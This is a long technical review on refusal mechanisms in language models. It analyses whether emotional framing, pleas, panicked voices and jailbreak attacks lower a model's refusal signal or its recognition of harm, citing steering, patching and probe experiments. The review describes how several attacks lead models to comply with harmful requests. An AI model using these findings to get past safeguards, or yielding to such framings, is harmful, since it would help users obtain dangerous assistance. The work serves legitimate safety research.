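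Restoring the refusal signal brings back refusal under both refusal suppression and changed harm recognition, because the refusal signal is the last step before the model writes its response. Only measuring the harmfulness signal can distinguish these two mechanisms. The first-token score is the least informative measurement because all three mechanisms can lower it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

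Suppose a model refuses to tell a user how to read a partner's messages in secret, but complies when the user adds that they feel desperate. For the plain request, the harmfulness signal is 8, the refusal signal is 6 and the first-token refusal score is 3, where a score above zero favours refusal. All the numbers in this example are invented. The table shows four patterns the emotional version could produce.

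| Pattern | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | First-token score | Score after restoring harmfulness | Score after restoring refusal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 3 | Refusal suppression |
| B | 3 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 3 | Changed harm recognition |
| C | 3 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 3 | Refusal suppression, plus a separate loss of harm recognition |
| D | 8 | 6 | −2 | −2 | −2 | Downstream change |

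Patterns B and C have identical signals, scores and answers, so a researcher who only measured the signals would attribute both to changed harm recognition. The two patterns differ when the harmfulness signal is restored. In B, the refusal signal also returns to 6, so the loss of harm recognition must have caused the drop in refusal. In C, the refusal signal stays at 2, so the framing must have lowered the two signals by separate routes.

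The amount of steering matters. With $s$ for the refusal signal and $\hat{r}$ for the refusal direction, the restored activation is

$$x' = x_{\text{emotional}} + (s_{\text{plain}} - s_{\text{emotional}})\,\hat{r}.$$

This adds 4 units in pattern A and nothing in pattern D, because the signal never fell there. If the researcher added 4 units in pattern D anyway, the model would probably refuse, since adding enough of this direction makes models refuse even questions about yoga. That refusal would not be evidence about the effect of the framing. As a check, the researcher can add the same 4 units to harmless emotional requests, which the model should still answer.

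Real results will rarely be this clean, so it helps to calculate how much of the change a restoration undoes. With $M$ for the first-token score:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{M_{\text{restored}} - M_{\text{emotional}}}{M_{\text{plain}} - M_{\text{emotional}}}$$

If restoring refusal in pattern A raised the score only to 1, the share would be 3/5, which would suggest that part of the effect reached the answer by another route.

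### Why restoring a signal is stronger evidence than seeing it fall

New wording changes an activation in many directions at once, so the refusal signal may fall without affecting the model's answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes an experiment that inserted into GPT-OSS's reasoning increasingly forceful arguments that a harmful request was acceptable. The refusal signal fell steadily as the arguments got stronger, and the strongest version turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance. But the experiment also measured movement along 500 random directions, matched to the natural spread of the activations. Along about one in five of them, the activations moved as far as they did along the refusal direction. The fall in the refusal signal accompanied a real change in behaviour, but it is not evidence that the refusal direction caused the change.

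Restoring the refusal signal tests only part of the causal claim. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, while disrupting it tests whether it is necessary. To run the second test here, an experimenter would lower the plain request's refusal signal by the amount the framing removed and check whether the model complies.

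Restoring a signal and lowering it can lead to different conclusions. If refusal requires two signals and the framing lowers both, restoring one won't bring refusal back, even though lowering either would be enough to stop it. If either signal is enough for refusal, restoring one will bring refusal back, but lowering one won't stop it. Because models have several refusal directions, failing to restore refusal along one of them is only weak evidence against refusal suppression.

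Steering can also restore refusal by changing a component that the framing never changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a direction can combine two components, one that differs between two prompts but doesn't affect the output, and one that affects the output but is the same for both prompts. Suppose activations have two numbers, only the second affects refusal, and the plain and emotional requests have activations (4, 1) and (0, 1). Their projections onto the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) are 3.5 and 0.7. Moving the emotional request along this direction until its projection is 3.5 gives (2, 3). The model may then refuse because the second number has tripled, even though the framing never changed that number. The reverse test is misleading in the same way, because lowering the plain request's projection to 0.7 gives (2, −1). Copying the plain request's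 whole activation into the emotional run would expose the mistake, since the second number would stay at 1.

Random directions are a necessary control here too. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) added them to the reply-inversion task, in which a model says whether a request could cause harm. In an earlier run on Llama 3.1 8B without this control, steering with the harmfulness direction reversed 23% of replies. In the controlled run, on 100 requests, the harmfulness direction reversed none, while random directions of the same length reversed many, because steering that strongly left the model close to undecided.

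This weakens the main evidence that the harmfulness and refusal signals work separately, at least for this model. It doesn't refute *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, because that paper used other models and the controlled run tested only very large pushes at a single layer. But a study of emotional framing that restores the harmfulness signal needs to show that a random push of the same size doesn't have the same effect.

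### Length, position and depth

Emotional text makes a prompt longer, and extra text of any kind can affect a model. The experiment should therefore compare the emotional text with a calm passage of similar length and form, as Miao and colleagues did with their matched calm and distressed openings.

The position of the emotional text also matters. A plea after the request changes the last instruction token, where researchers measure the harmfulness signal, and that alone may shift the measurement. A plea before the request avoids this but can change how the model represents every word that follows. Testing both orders helps, because a plea after the request cannot change the activations at the request's tokens.

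Choosing a layer is harder. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched acceptable and unacceptable requests to find the layers where removing harmful content still changed Llama 3.1 8B's refusal signal. The signal responded at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at 16, which suggests that the refusal was already determined by then. A researcher who restored a signal too late would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the change was downstream.

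But the harmfulness and refusal directions that Chua and colleagues measured in this model nearly coincide around layer 12, where an intervention can still change the decision. The two signals are easy to tell apart in the late layers, but intervening there may be too late to change the decision. A study of Llama 3.1 8B would therefore have to measure and steer at several layers, and even then it might not distinguish refusal suppression from changed harm recognition.

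### Requests that are too easy to refuse, and reasons that matter

A model may refuse a request so firmly that a plea has no visible effect on its answers. If the first-token score falls from 7 to 5, the probability of a refusal opening drops from 99.9% to 99.3%, and a few hundred full answers would probably not show the difference. The score is worth reporting because it would show the change.

Internal measurements can have the same problem. For requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% to 100% of the time, Reblitz-Richardson found that copying in activations from a matched request raised the refusal signal in some cases and lowered it in others, with no consistent pattern. The same intervention changed the model's moral judgements consistently, so the method worked, and the likely problem was that refusal had no room to change.

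The first test on GPT-OSS was even more misleading. Inserting an argument into the reasoning reversed none of seven refusals, which made the model's refusals look irreversible. In the later test, graded arguments reversed 6 of 10. The two results don't conflict much, because zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of about 40%.

The usual solution is to pick requests the model refuses about half the time. But GPT-OSS refused nearly every request either almost always or almost never. With a model like that, researchers have to vary the strength of the framing instead.

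A sympathetic reason may also change how harmful a request actually is. Suppose a user asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous and adds that their toddler has just swallowed some. The harmfulness signal should fall, and the model should answer. In the table of predictions this counts as changed harm recognition, even though the reassessment is sensible. The signals can't distinguish a sensible reassessment from a mistaken one, so researchers also need people to rate how harmful each version of the request is.

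### Does the direction follow style instead of danger?

Researchers usually compute the harmfulness and refusal directions from neutrally worded requests. Applied to emotional requests, those directions may respond to the style. One check is to add the same emotional text to harmful requests $H$ and harmless ones $B$ and compare the changes in the average signal $\bar{s}$:

$$\big(\bar{s}_{H,\text{emotional}} - \bar{s}_{H,\text{plain}}\big) - \big(\bar{s}_{B,\text{emotional}} - \bar{s}_{B,\text{plain}}\big)$$

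If the signal falls by 2 for both groups, this difference is zero, and the direction may be measuring only style. However, a uniform drop could still make the model comply with a borderline request if later layers use the signal, so the researcher would need to restore the signal even then.

There is good evidence that classifiers trained to detect harm rely on style. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that distinguished harmful from harmless requests with at least 98% accuracy on data like their training data. The same kind of probe caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two collections outside its training data. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something innocent and kept the grammar, for instance turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of the innocent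 versions as harmful. Rewording those versions removed most of these errors, so the probes had been responding largely to phrasing.

A 2026 forum post goes further and claims that the refusal direction reflects grammar rather than danger. Each of its 20 sets of texts contains a command and a factual statement about something harmful, and a command and a factual statement about something harmless. The post measures how much register (command or statement) and content (harmful or harmless) affect the texts' projections onto the refusal direction in nine models, from the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Partial η², the share of variance that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content. For a second direction, computed only from commands so that register could not influence it, the figures were 0.613 and 0.006.

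These numbers provide little evidence about the refusal direction that other researchers study, because the post uses a custom metric. It computes a direction from 15 pairs of stock phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", by finding the main axis along which the differences between them vary. It averages activations over all tokens, halfway through the model. The post uses no harmful requests to compute this direction, and it reports only projections, with no steering or ablation to show that the direction affects refusal. The metric ranked requests nearly the same way in models that almost never refuse as in chat models, which suggests that the direction captures something other than refusal. A statement about candles asks for nothing, so a large difference between commands and statements may only show that the direction distinguishes requests from other text.

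The second direction is a more serious challenge because it comes from matched harmful and harmless commands. But the post again uses the main axis of variation, which it finds by principal component analysis. The standard version of that method first subtracts the average difference between the pairs, which is what a difference in means keeps. If the post followed the standard procedure, it removed the most consistent difference between harmful and harmless commands before computing the direction.

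Many emotional rewrites turn commands into questions. If the refusal direction is even partly sensitive to grammar, the measured refusal signal could fall because of that change rather than the emotion. The plain and emotional versions should therefore have the same grammatical form.

### How refusal develops across the prompt

Experiments that change a single word show that grammar can't be the whole explanation. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of requests that differed only in one word, such as "bomb" or "cake". When they copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, a few layers and one token position at a time, the model often refused the harmless request. Since both requests had the same grammar, the copied activations must have carried information about content.

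The effect depended heavily on position. Copying activations at the harmful word worked even in early layers. At the next token, the effect appeared suddenly in the middle layers, where it was strongest. It faded over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. In a larger test on Llama 3.2 3B, copying at the token after the harmful word made the model refuse more than 60% of the time at best, compared with about 30% for the last token.

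A single reading at the end of the prompt can therefore miss much of what happened earlier. Hu and colleagues tested such a reading as a detector, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless requests designed to look harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 13% of plainly harmful requests and under 1% of harmful requests ending in a string that an algorithm had chosen to prevent refusal. A detector trained on many tokens and layers caught 98% of the first group and 85% of the second. That detector is also a much more flexible classifier, so where the readings are taken may not explain the whole gap.

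Where the signal is measured matters most when a plea follows the request, because the plea can change the signal at the end of the prompt but not around the harmful word. Refusal suppression would then weaken the final signal and leave the early one intact, and measuring only at the end of the prompt would miss the intact signal.

The effect at the last token may also have been weak because later layers could still draw on the word "cake" earlier in the prompt, undoing some of the change made by the copied activation. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, copying tests only whether an activation is sufficient to produce an effect, not whether it is necessary. They also don't know how well their choice of layers carries over to models of 70 billion parameters or more.

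### When the mechanism differs between models or requests

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* suggests that the harmfulness signal feeds the refusal signal differently in different models, whereas all three mechanisms assume it does so in the same way in every model. In OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, copying a set of moral directions between matched requests reproduced 24% of the full effect on refusal, no more than copying a single harm direction did (33%). In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions reproduced 85% and the harm direction 59%. If that difference is real, a plea that makes the user seem more deserving, without making the request seem safer, could weaken refusal in Llama but not in OLMo.

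Different wordings can also work differently in the same model. Chua and colleagues plotted both signals for successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Attacks that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high, as refusal suppression predicts. Attacks that hid the request in computer code lowered both. None of the three mechanisms predicts the result for attacks that reworded the request, where the harmfulness signal fell and the model complied even though the refusal signal stayed active.

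For the persona and rewording attacks, both signals were strong again once the model was writing its harmful answer. Measurements taken only during the answer would have suggested that the attacks affected neither signal.

Averages can hide such differences. In the invented example, if half the requests followed pattern A and half pattern B, the average harmfulness signal would fall from 8 to 5.5 and the average refusal signal from 6 to 2. That looks like a modest loss of harm recognition combined with some refusal suppression, but no single request would show that combination. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting the change in both signals for each request.

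## Does emotional framing lower the refusal signal?

The most direct test so far suggests that merely stating a feeling doesn't lower the refusal signal. Miao and colleagues added expressions of distress to requests and found that the signal rose slightly for harmless requests and barely changed for harmful ones. A panicked voice lowered the signal in one speech model, but so did fast speech with no particular emotion. Nobody appears to have measured the signal while a user pleads or tells a sympathetic story.

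### Why a fall seemed likely

The expectation comes partly from work on adversarial suffixes. These are strings, often gibberish, that an algorithm picks because they prevent refusal when added to the end of a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues examined one such suffix in a small Qwen model. The suffix lowered the refusal signal for harmful requests to about the level for harmless ones, while a random string of the same length left it high. Attention consists of many units called heads, and the heads that normally add most to the refusal signal attended to the suffix instead of the request.

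The experiment is good evidence that added text can lower the refusal signal, but it provides no evidence that emotional text does. The algorithm chose that suffix because it stopped refusals, and nobody selects an ordinary plea that way. A plea at the end of a request could still conceivably affect the same attention heads in the same way.

Attacks written in ordinary language are more relevant to the question. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* covers suffixes, prompt templates and persuasion. At the end of the prompt, the activations for these attacks were closer to those for accepted harmless requests than to those for refused harmful ones, so the refusal signal was low overall. Persuasion can include emotional appeals, but the results don't separate them from other techniques. The low signal may also reflect how the attacks were selected. The paper tested a harm detector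 on attacks that had worked, and if this result also comes from successful attacks, it shows little more than that the model complied.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar comparison for harmful requests reworded to look innocent. GPT-4o turned each one back into a plainly harmful request to allow a feature-by-feature comparison. In Gemma, the innocent rewording weakened the features linked to harm, probably because those features respond to particular words and the harmful verbs had been replaced. It weakened the refusal features even more.

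Some successful attacks, such as the rewording attacks that Chua and colleagues plotted, don't lower the refusal signal at all. So emotional framing could make a model comply without lowering the signal.

### Measuring the signal under distress

Miao and colleagues took 256 harmless and 256 harmful requests from four public test sets. Many of the harmless ones came from XSTest and OR-Bench, which collect requests that sound dangerous but aren't. Before each request they put a short first-person opening, in either a calm or a distressed version. In one pair, the user's stomach is at ease in the calm version and knotted with anxiety in the distressed one. The 48 pairs fell into six families, including naming the feeling, describing bodily symptoms, struggling to think and holding the distress back. A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a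 five-point scale, and in the 64 complete pairs they checked, the opening never changed the task or how harmful it was.

The researchers used half of the requests to find the refusal direction and kept the other half for testing, along with two pairs of openings from each family. To find the direction, they trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B rather than taking a difference in means. Each probe was trained only on requests with calm openings, and predicted from the last prompt token whether the model would refuse. They kept the most accurate probe for each model, which was at layer 22 in Llama and layer 25 in Qwen.

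The probe's weights $\beta$ apply to activations that have been rescaled so that every dimension has the same spread. Dividing by the original spreads, which form the diagonal matrix $S$, turns them back into a direction in the residual stream:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{S^{-1}\beta}{\lVert S^{-1}\beta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta q = \frac{\hat{r}\cdot\big(x_{\text{distressed}} - x_{\text{calm}}\big)}{\sigma}$$

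Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the refusal signal across requests with calm openings. The normalised shift $\Delta q$ therefore measures how far distress moves a request towards refusal, in units of the ordinary variation between requests.

Miao and colleagues tested whether the direction also affects refusal by pushing activations one standard deviation towards refusal. In Llama, the first-token refusal score rose by 0.63, compared with 0.30 for a random direction, and the refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 18.23% to 22.92%. In Qwen, the score rose by 0.41, compared with 0.26 for a random direction, and the refusal rate stayed at 5.73%. The Qwen direction therefore predicts refusal very well but affects it only weakly at that strength.

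Partly for this reason, they also built a refusal subspace, a set of directions instead of a single one. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and kept the 32 whose directions were closest to the refusal direction or its opposite. An equally strong push within this subspace raised refusals of harmless requests to 32.81% in Llama and 12.50% in Qwen, compared with 22.40% and 5.21% for a push within a random subspace.

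### Which way the signal moved

Distress moved harmless requests towards refusal by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen. It moved harmful requests by −0.04 and +0.01, respectively. If distress suppressed the refusal signal, the signal should have fallen clearly for harmful requests, but neither model showed a clear fall.

Distress shifted harmless requests only slightly. If refused and accepted requests form two tight groups of about equal size, the groups are two standard deviations apart, and distress moved a typical harmless request about a tenth of that distance. It also moved harmless requests 0.20 standard deviations further than harmful ones in both models, so emotional style alone probably doesn't explain the shifts.

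The result for harmful requests is limited because both models already refused nearly all of them. After a distressed opening, Llama gave no harmful answers and Qwen gave one. A model's internal response may differ for borderline requests, where an emotional appeal seems most likely to matter, so these data can't rule out a fall in the refusal signal for those requests.

The comparison also has no plain version of the request. The control text describes the user as calm, which is also a statement about emotion and a slightly odd one to put before a question about something like writing a story. Distress may make models more cautious, or an assurance of calm may make them less cautious. Adding a condition with no opening, or with an opening about something dull, would help distinguish these explanations.

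### How much of the effect goes through the signal?

Distress also made both models refuse more harmless requests. By the paper's main measure, an average over three test sets, the refusal rate rose from 18.23% to 21.35% in Llama and fourfold in Qwen. The number of refusals rose from 22 to 25 out of 128 requests in Llama and from 8 to 27 in Qwen, so Llama's increase was only three requests.

To test whether the internal shift caused these changes, Miao and colleagues reversed it. They calculated the average change that distress produced in each of the 32 features, converted those changes back into a single vector, and subtracted it from the activation at the last prompt token. They compared this with a push along the single refusal direction and with two random controls. The table gives the change in the first-token score relative to the calm version, and the refusal rate for harmless requests.

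| | Llama: score | Llama: refusals (%) | Qwen: score | Qwen: refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm opening | 0.00 | 18.23 | 0.00 | 5.73 |
| Distressed opening | 0.73 | 21.35 | 3.23 | 22.92 |
| Random direction | 0.75 | 21.35 | 3.40 | 22.92 |
| Random features | 0.78 | 21.35 | 3.37 | 21.35 |
| Refusal direction reversed | 0.71 | 21.35 | 3.18 | 20.31 |
| Refusal subspace reversed | 0.61 | 20.83 | 2.09 | 18.75 |

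Reversing the single direction undid about 3% of the change in score in Llama and 2% in Qwen. The random controls moved the scores at least as much, though upwards. Reversing the subspace undid 16% of the change in Llama and 35% in Qwen. This is a real effect, since neither random control had nearly as large an effect.

The single-direction test may be slightly unfair. Its push was apparently sized to move the refusal signal as far as the subspace reversal did. The 32 features account for only 30.2% of the average shift along the refusal direction in Llama and 59.0% in Qwen, so the push probably left some of the shift in place. But removing the rest would have made little difference. When the researchers pushed activations one standard deviation away from refusal, the score fell by 0.54 in Llama and 0.39 in Qwen. If the effect is proportional, cancelling shifts of 0.16 and 0.21 standard deviations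 would lower the scores by 0.09 and 0.08, or about 12% of the change in Llama and 3% in Qwen.

The subspace reversal did much better than the single-direction push, even though it moved the activation no further along the refusal direction. Nearly all of its extra effect must therefore have come from changes at right angles to that direction. Those changes could belong to other refusal directions, which would fit the evidence that models have several. They could also involve something that merely tends to accompany refusal, such as apologising or expressing concern. The features were chosen by their angle to the refusal direction, which doesn't show what they represent.

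The single-direction test is evidence that the effect doesn't grow in proportion to movement along the refusal direction. This makes it unreliable to scale up the subspace result, in which 30.2% of the shift accounts for 16% of the change in Llama's score. Proportional scaling would attribute 54% of the change to the whole shift in Llama and 60% in Qwen.

After the subspace reversal, 84% of the change in score remained in Llama and 65% in Qwen. Part of the remaining change may still come from refusal. The researchers intervened at only one token in one fairly late layer, so later layers could have used information about the distressed opening from earlier tokens to restore some of what the reversal had removed. Refusal directions outside the 32 features could have contributed too. The rest of the change may have come from a mechanism unrelated to refusal.

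The effect on full answers was smaller still. In Llama, the subspace reversal lowered the refusal rate by 0.52 points, which is one OR-Bench request. This may well be the paper's example of a successful reversal in Llama, an OR-Bench request for help with a fictional story about something like a deception. In Qwen, the subspace reversal lowered the rate by 4.17 points, about a quarter of the increase that distress had caused, while reversing random features lowered it by 1.57 points.

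Miao and colleagues also use the reversal as a remedy, amplifying it 20 times for Llama and 10 times for Qwen. At that strength it prevents many more refusals, but it also cuts Llama's refusals of calm requests from 18.23% to 4.17%. They warn that the amplified results don't measure how much of the behaviour the natural shift causes.

### Some of the refusals were sympathetic answers

The refusal rates in this experiment come from a rule that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" near the start of an answer, so an answer that begins by saying sorry for what the user is going through counts as a refusal even if it then helps. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also sorted the answers to the 128 harmless test requests by what each answer did. They repeated this after having Qwen rewrite the requests to make the distress part of the request itself. The rewriting worked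 for 124 of them.

| Type of answer | Llama: distressed opening | Llama: woven in | Qwen: distressed opening | Qwen: woven in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68 | 56 | 49 | 8 |
| Answer with sympathy | 30 | 27 | 61 | 78 |
| Sympathy without an answer | 5 | 34 | 10 | 36 |
| Explicit refusal | 25 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 128 | 124 | 128 | 124 |

The rule and the sorting both give 25 refusals for Llama with a distressed opening. For Qwen, the rule counted 27 refusals, but the sorting found 8 explicit refusals and 10 responses that offered only sympathy, so at least 9 of the 27 must have answered the question. The rule counted 8 refusals after calm openings. Without the same sorting for the calm versions, there's no way to tell how much Qwen's true refusal rate rose, but the fourfold increase is probably too high. Qwen still left 18 of the 128 harmless questions unanswered after distressed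 openings.

The first-token score has a similar problem, because "I'm sorry you're going through this" and "I'm sorry, but I can't help" start with the same words. In Qwen, distress multiplied the odds of a refusing first word over a complying one by about 25 ($e^{3.23}$), and some of that increase may have come from sympathetic replies. This would help explain why reversing the refusal direction made so little difference, since a sympathetic reply needn't depend on the refusal signal.

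The score also predicted individual answers poorly. It indicated refusal for 108 of Llama's 128 answers to distressed users, but Llama refused only 25 times. For Qwen, it indicated refusal for 17 answers and missed most of the answers that the rule counted as refusals.

When the distress was written into the request itself, explicit refusals nearly disappeared, but both models left more questions unanswered (41 of 124 in Llama and 38 of 124 in Qwen). Most of those replies offered only sympathy. Even the amplified reversal left most of these sympathy-only replies in place, reducing them from 34 to 33 in Llama and from 36 to 31 in Qwen, so they probably don't depend much on the refusal subspace. The researchers didn't report the refusal signal for these requests. They also had no calm version with the same sentence structure, so the rewriting itself could account for some of the difference.

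### A panicked voice

The best evidence that emotional framing lowers the refusal signal comes from speech. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) gave Qwen2-Audio recordings of 95 harmful requests, each spoken in several styles with the same wording. They counted an answer as harmful only if at least two of three automatic judges classified it as harmful and it had enough substance.

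| Delivery | Harmful answers (of 95) | Projection onto the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | +0.42 |
| Panicked | 38 | −0.31 |
| Angry | 35 | – |
| Fast | 32 | −0.18 |
| Commanding (different speaker) | 29 | −0.24 |
| Whispered | 28 | – |

With a panicked voice, the refusal signal fell by 0.73 and harmful answers became more than nine times as common. On its face, this is what refusal suppression would produce.

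The fast voice makes emotion a doubtful explanation. It lowered the signal by 0.60, 82% as much as panic did, and produced nearly as many harmful answers. Whispering worked almost as well as commanding. None of these recordings sounds like ordinary speech, and Qian and Li suggest that the signal may fall because developers included little unusual speech in the examples that taught the model to refuse. They also suggest that the model may treat a distressed voice as a sign of an emergency that calls for immediate help. Across all six deliveries, requests about self-harm did succeed most often, at 10 of 15, but requests about illegal activities were close behind, at 10 of 17.

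They present their internal measurements, which come from a different set of examples in this one model, as exploratory. To test causation, they searched 784 attention heads for one that both distinguished harmful from refusal-like activations and changed with a panicked voice. Restoring that head's activations on held-out examples made harmful answers less frequent, while a random replacement had little effect. This is encouraging, but they don't report the size of the improvement, and restoring one head is not the same as restoring the refusal signal. They also didn't measure the harmfulness signal, so a change in harm recognition could also explain the drop in harmful answers.

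Emotional wording had a much weaker effect than emotional delivery. When Qian and Li added urgency, anger or authority to the text and kept the voice flat, harmful answers rose from 4 to 11 of 95. They compare this with 44 for emotional delivery of neutral text, but 44 is also the number of requests for which at least one of the six recordings got a harmful answer. A fairer comparison is the 38 for a single panicked recording, which is still more than three times as high. The test of emotional wording is the part of this study closest to emotional framing in text, but Qian and Li don't report the refusal signal for it.

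Feng and colleagues found much smaller differences between voices. Qian and Li also tested SALMONN and got harmful answers to 39.8% of requests when success with any of six deliveries counted, compared with 5.1% to 7.2% for plain text and neutral speech. Feng's team had measured 34.2% for SALMONN 7B with a neutral voice alone. These baselines are so far apart that the experiments must differ in more than the emotions they tested, perhaps in how they judged answers. Feng's team measured only behaviour and did not establish the cause, so the fall in Qwen2-Audio's refusal signal has not been replicated in another model.

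### Pleas, reasons and pressure

The distressed users in the text experiment didn't ask for leniency, explain why they needed an answer, connect their feelings to the task or tell the model that a refusal would hurt them. A statement of anxiety before an unrelated question is a reason for concern about the user but hardly a reason to make an exception, so a rise in the refusal signal is unsurprising. This result doesn't show that the signal would also rise, or even hold steady, if the user said that a sick child depended on the answer.

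No published study appears to have measured the refusal signal for that kind of request, or for a plea. Studies have used the necessary pairs of prompts but measured only the answers. Wang and colleagues compared refusal with and without pressure, and they had a tool for examining the models' internals, a sparse autoencoder, which they used to find a feature linked to sycophancy. They used that feature to change how the models learned, not to measure how pressure affects the refusal signal.

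Panda and Rai's pleading rewrites got fewer harmful answers than plain requests, while their compassionate rewrites got slightly more. The behavioural results therefore don't show whether emotional framing raises or lowers the refusal signal either.

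## Does emotional framing make the request look less harmful to the model?

Emotional framing might make a request look less harmful to the model, especially when the framing is a sympathetic story, but no published study appears to have measured the harmfulness signal with and without it. The closest evidence comes from persuasion attacks. In one model, about three quarters of the persuasion prompts that got past its safety training still registered internally as harmful. This suggests that persuasion suppresses refusal rather than changing how the model recognises harm, but only slightly, because a request can still register as harmful after its harmfulness signal has fallen.

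### When should a story change the judgement?

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. The answer would help both thieves and people who have locked themselves out. Theft becomes less likely if the user adds that a dog is trapped inside on a hot day, but not if they add only that they have had a terrible week.

Some invented numbers make the difference exact. Say that 10% of the people who ask this are thieves, and that 30% of honest askers but only 10% of thieves would mention a dog. Then

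$$P(\text{thief} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.036.$$

If thieves and honest people mention a dreadful week equally often, the probability that the requester is a thief stays at 10%, so a model whose harmfulness signal drops in response has made a mistake. A drop in response to the story about the dog is justified, but it may not stay justified. If thieves learn that the story works and 60% of them start telling it, the probability rises to about 18%, and the story should make the model more cautious.

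The dog also makes the consequences of refusing worse. A model could answer because helping matters more, without representing theft as any less likely. The harmfulness signal would then stay high while the refusal signal fell. This is the pattern expected from refusal suppression, even though the decision to answer would be reasonable.

### From the content of a request to a refusal

A change in harm recognition affects the answer only if the refusal signal depends on how the model represents the request. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of Gemma 2 2B, traces this dependence for three harmless requests that the model normally answers. The requests are for a strategy for hugging a person, help testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and a way to get a client to pay for a service.

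The study asks which changes early in the model would most affect the refusal signal $s$ at layer 15. It takes the gradient of $s$ with respect to the activations at layer 5, and compares this gradient with the direction $d_j$ of each sparse-autoencoder feature, adding up over the prompt's tokens:

$$\text{score}_j = \sum_i d_j \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i^{(5)}}$$

A high score means that strengthening the feature would raise the refusal signal. For the hugging request, features for sexual content, sexual violence and domination scored highest, and features for social gestures, farewells and greetings scored lowest. When the researchers added one of the high-scoring features to the prompt's activations, Gemma refused and talked about consent or assault. Adding a "scam" feature to the payment request made Gemma refuse to help with a scam.

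So the same words can lead to an answer or a refusal depending on which reading of them the model represents more strongly. A story about comforting a bereaved friend might strengthen the social-gesture features and lower the refusal signal. Distress might instead strengthen features for danger or self-harm, which would fit the small rise in the refusal signal that Miao and colleagues measured for harmless requests. Both explanations are guesses, since the study of these features covers only three hand-written requests at one arbitrarily chosen layer. It also reports no attempt to turn a refusal into an answer by adding the harmless features, which is the effect a sympathetic story would need to have.

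A story that only makes the user seem more deserving may have less effect, because refusal in some models depends more on harm than on wider moral considerations. In the OLMo 3 experiments in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablating the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but lowered the model's score on moral judgements only from 0.75 to 0.73. The model had acquired its moral representations before developers trained it to refuse.

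Later layers turn the decision into words. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each attention head in Llama 2 7B directly pushes the model toward a refusing word such as "Sorry" over an agreeing word such as "Sure". One head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and a different head in layer 26 contributed most to agreeing to safe ones.

Because these heads are separate, an attack can affect one without the other. In He et al.'s tests on Llama 2 7B, two of the seven attacks left the refusal head at 99.97% of its usual level for harmful requests, while the agreement head rose from about zero to 98% of its usual level for safe ones. These figures don't support the paper's claim that all seven attacks suppress the refusal components. Recognising harm may therefore activate a refusal head without producing a refusal.

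### Do successful attacks share a loss of harm recognition?

The main evidence that attacks change harm recognition comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They collected 352 harmful requests and 26 kinds of attack, and tested seven models. For each attack $j$ that worked often enough, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average change that the attack makes to the activation at the end of the instruction:

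$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D}\big(x_j(p) - x(p)\big)$$

Here $x_j(p)$ is the activation for request $p$ with the attack, $x(p)$ is the activation without it, and $D$ contains 282 requests. In the four models that were easier to attack, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for different attacks ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Ball and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks share a common mechanism.

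Much of that similarity could come from the arithmetic. Every vector subtracts the same average, the one for plain requests. Suppose that, leaving aside whatever they all share, the average activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ for two attacks and $b$ for plain requests are perpendicular and equally long. The attacks then have nothing in common, but their vectors still do:

$$\cos(a_1 - b,\; a_2 - b) = \frac{b \cdot b}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert b \rVert \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\lVert b \rVert} = \frac{1}{2}$$

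Ball and colleagues compared the jailbreak vectors with two control vectors and found lower cosines. One control contrasts happy and sad statements, so it doesn't subtract the plain requests. The other contrasts harmful requests in Italian and English, so it does subtract the plain requests, but it adds no text to them. Their collection contains a better control that they didn't use this way. It is a near-copy of one successful attack, but it worked less than 5% of the time in all four models.

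The steering results are more convincing. For each attack, the researchers ran the model on about 20 previously successful prompts while subtracting the jailbreak vectors from that attack and the others. They then removed each vector's component along a harmfulness direction and repeated the test. If attacks work by lowering harm recognition, the reduced vectors should be worse at stopping them. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

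| Model | Jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
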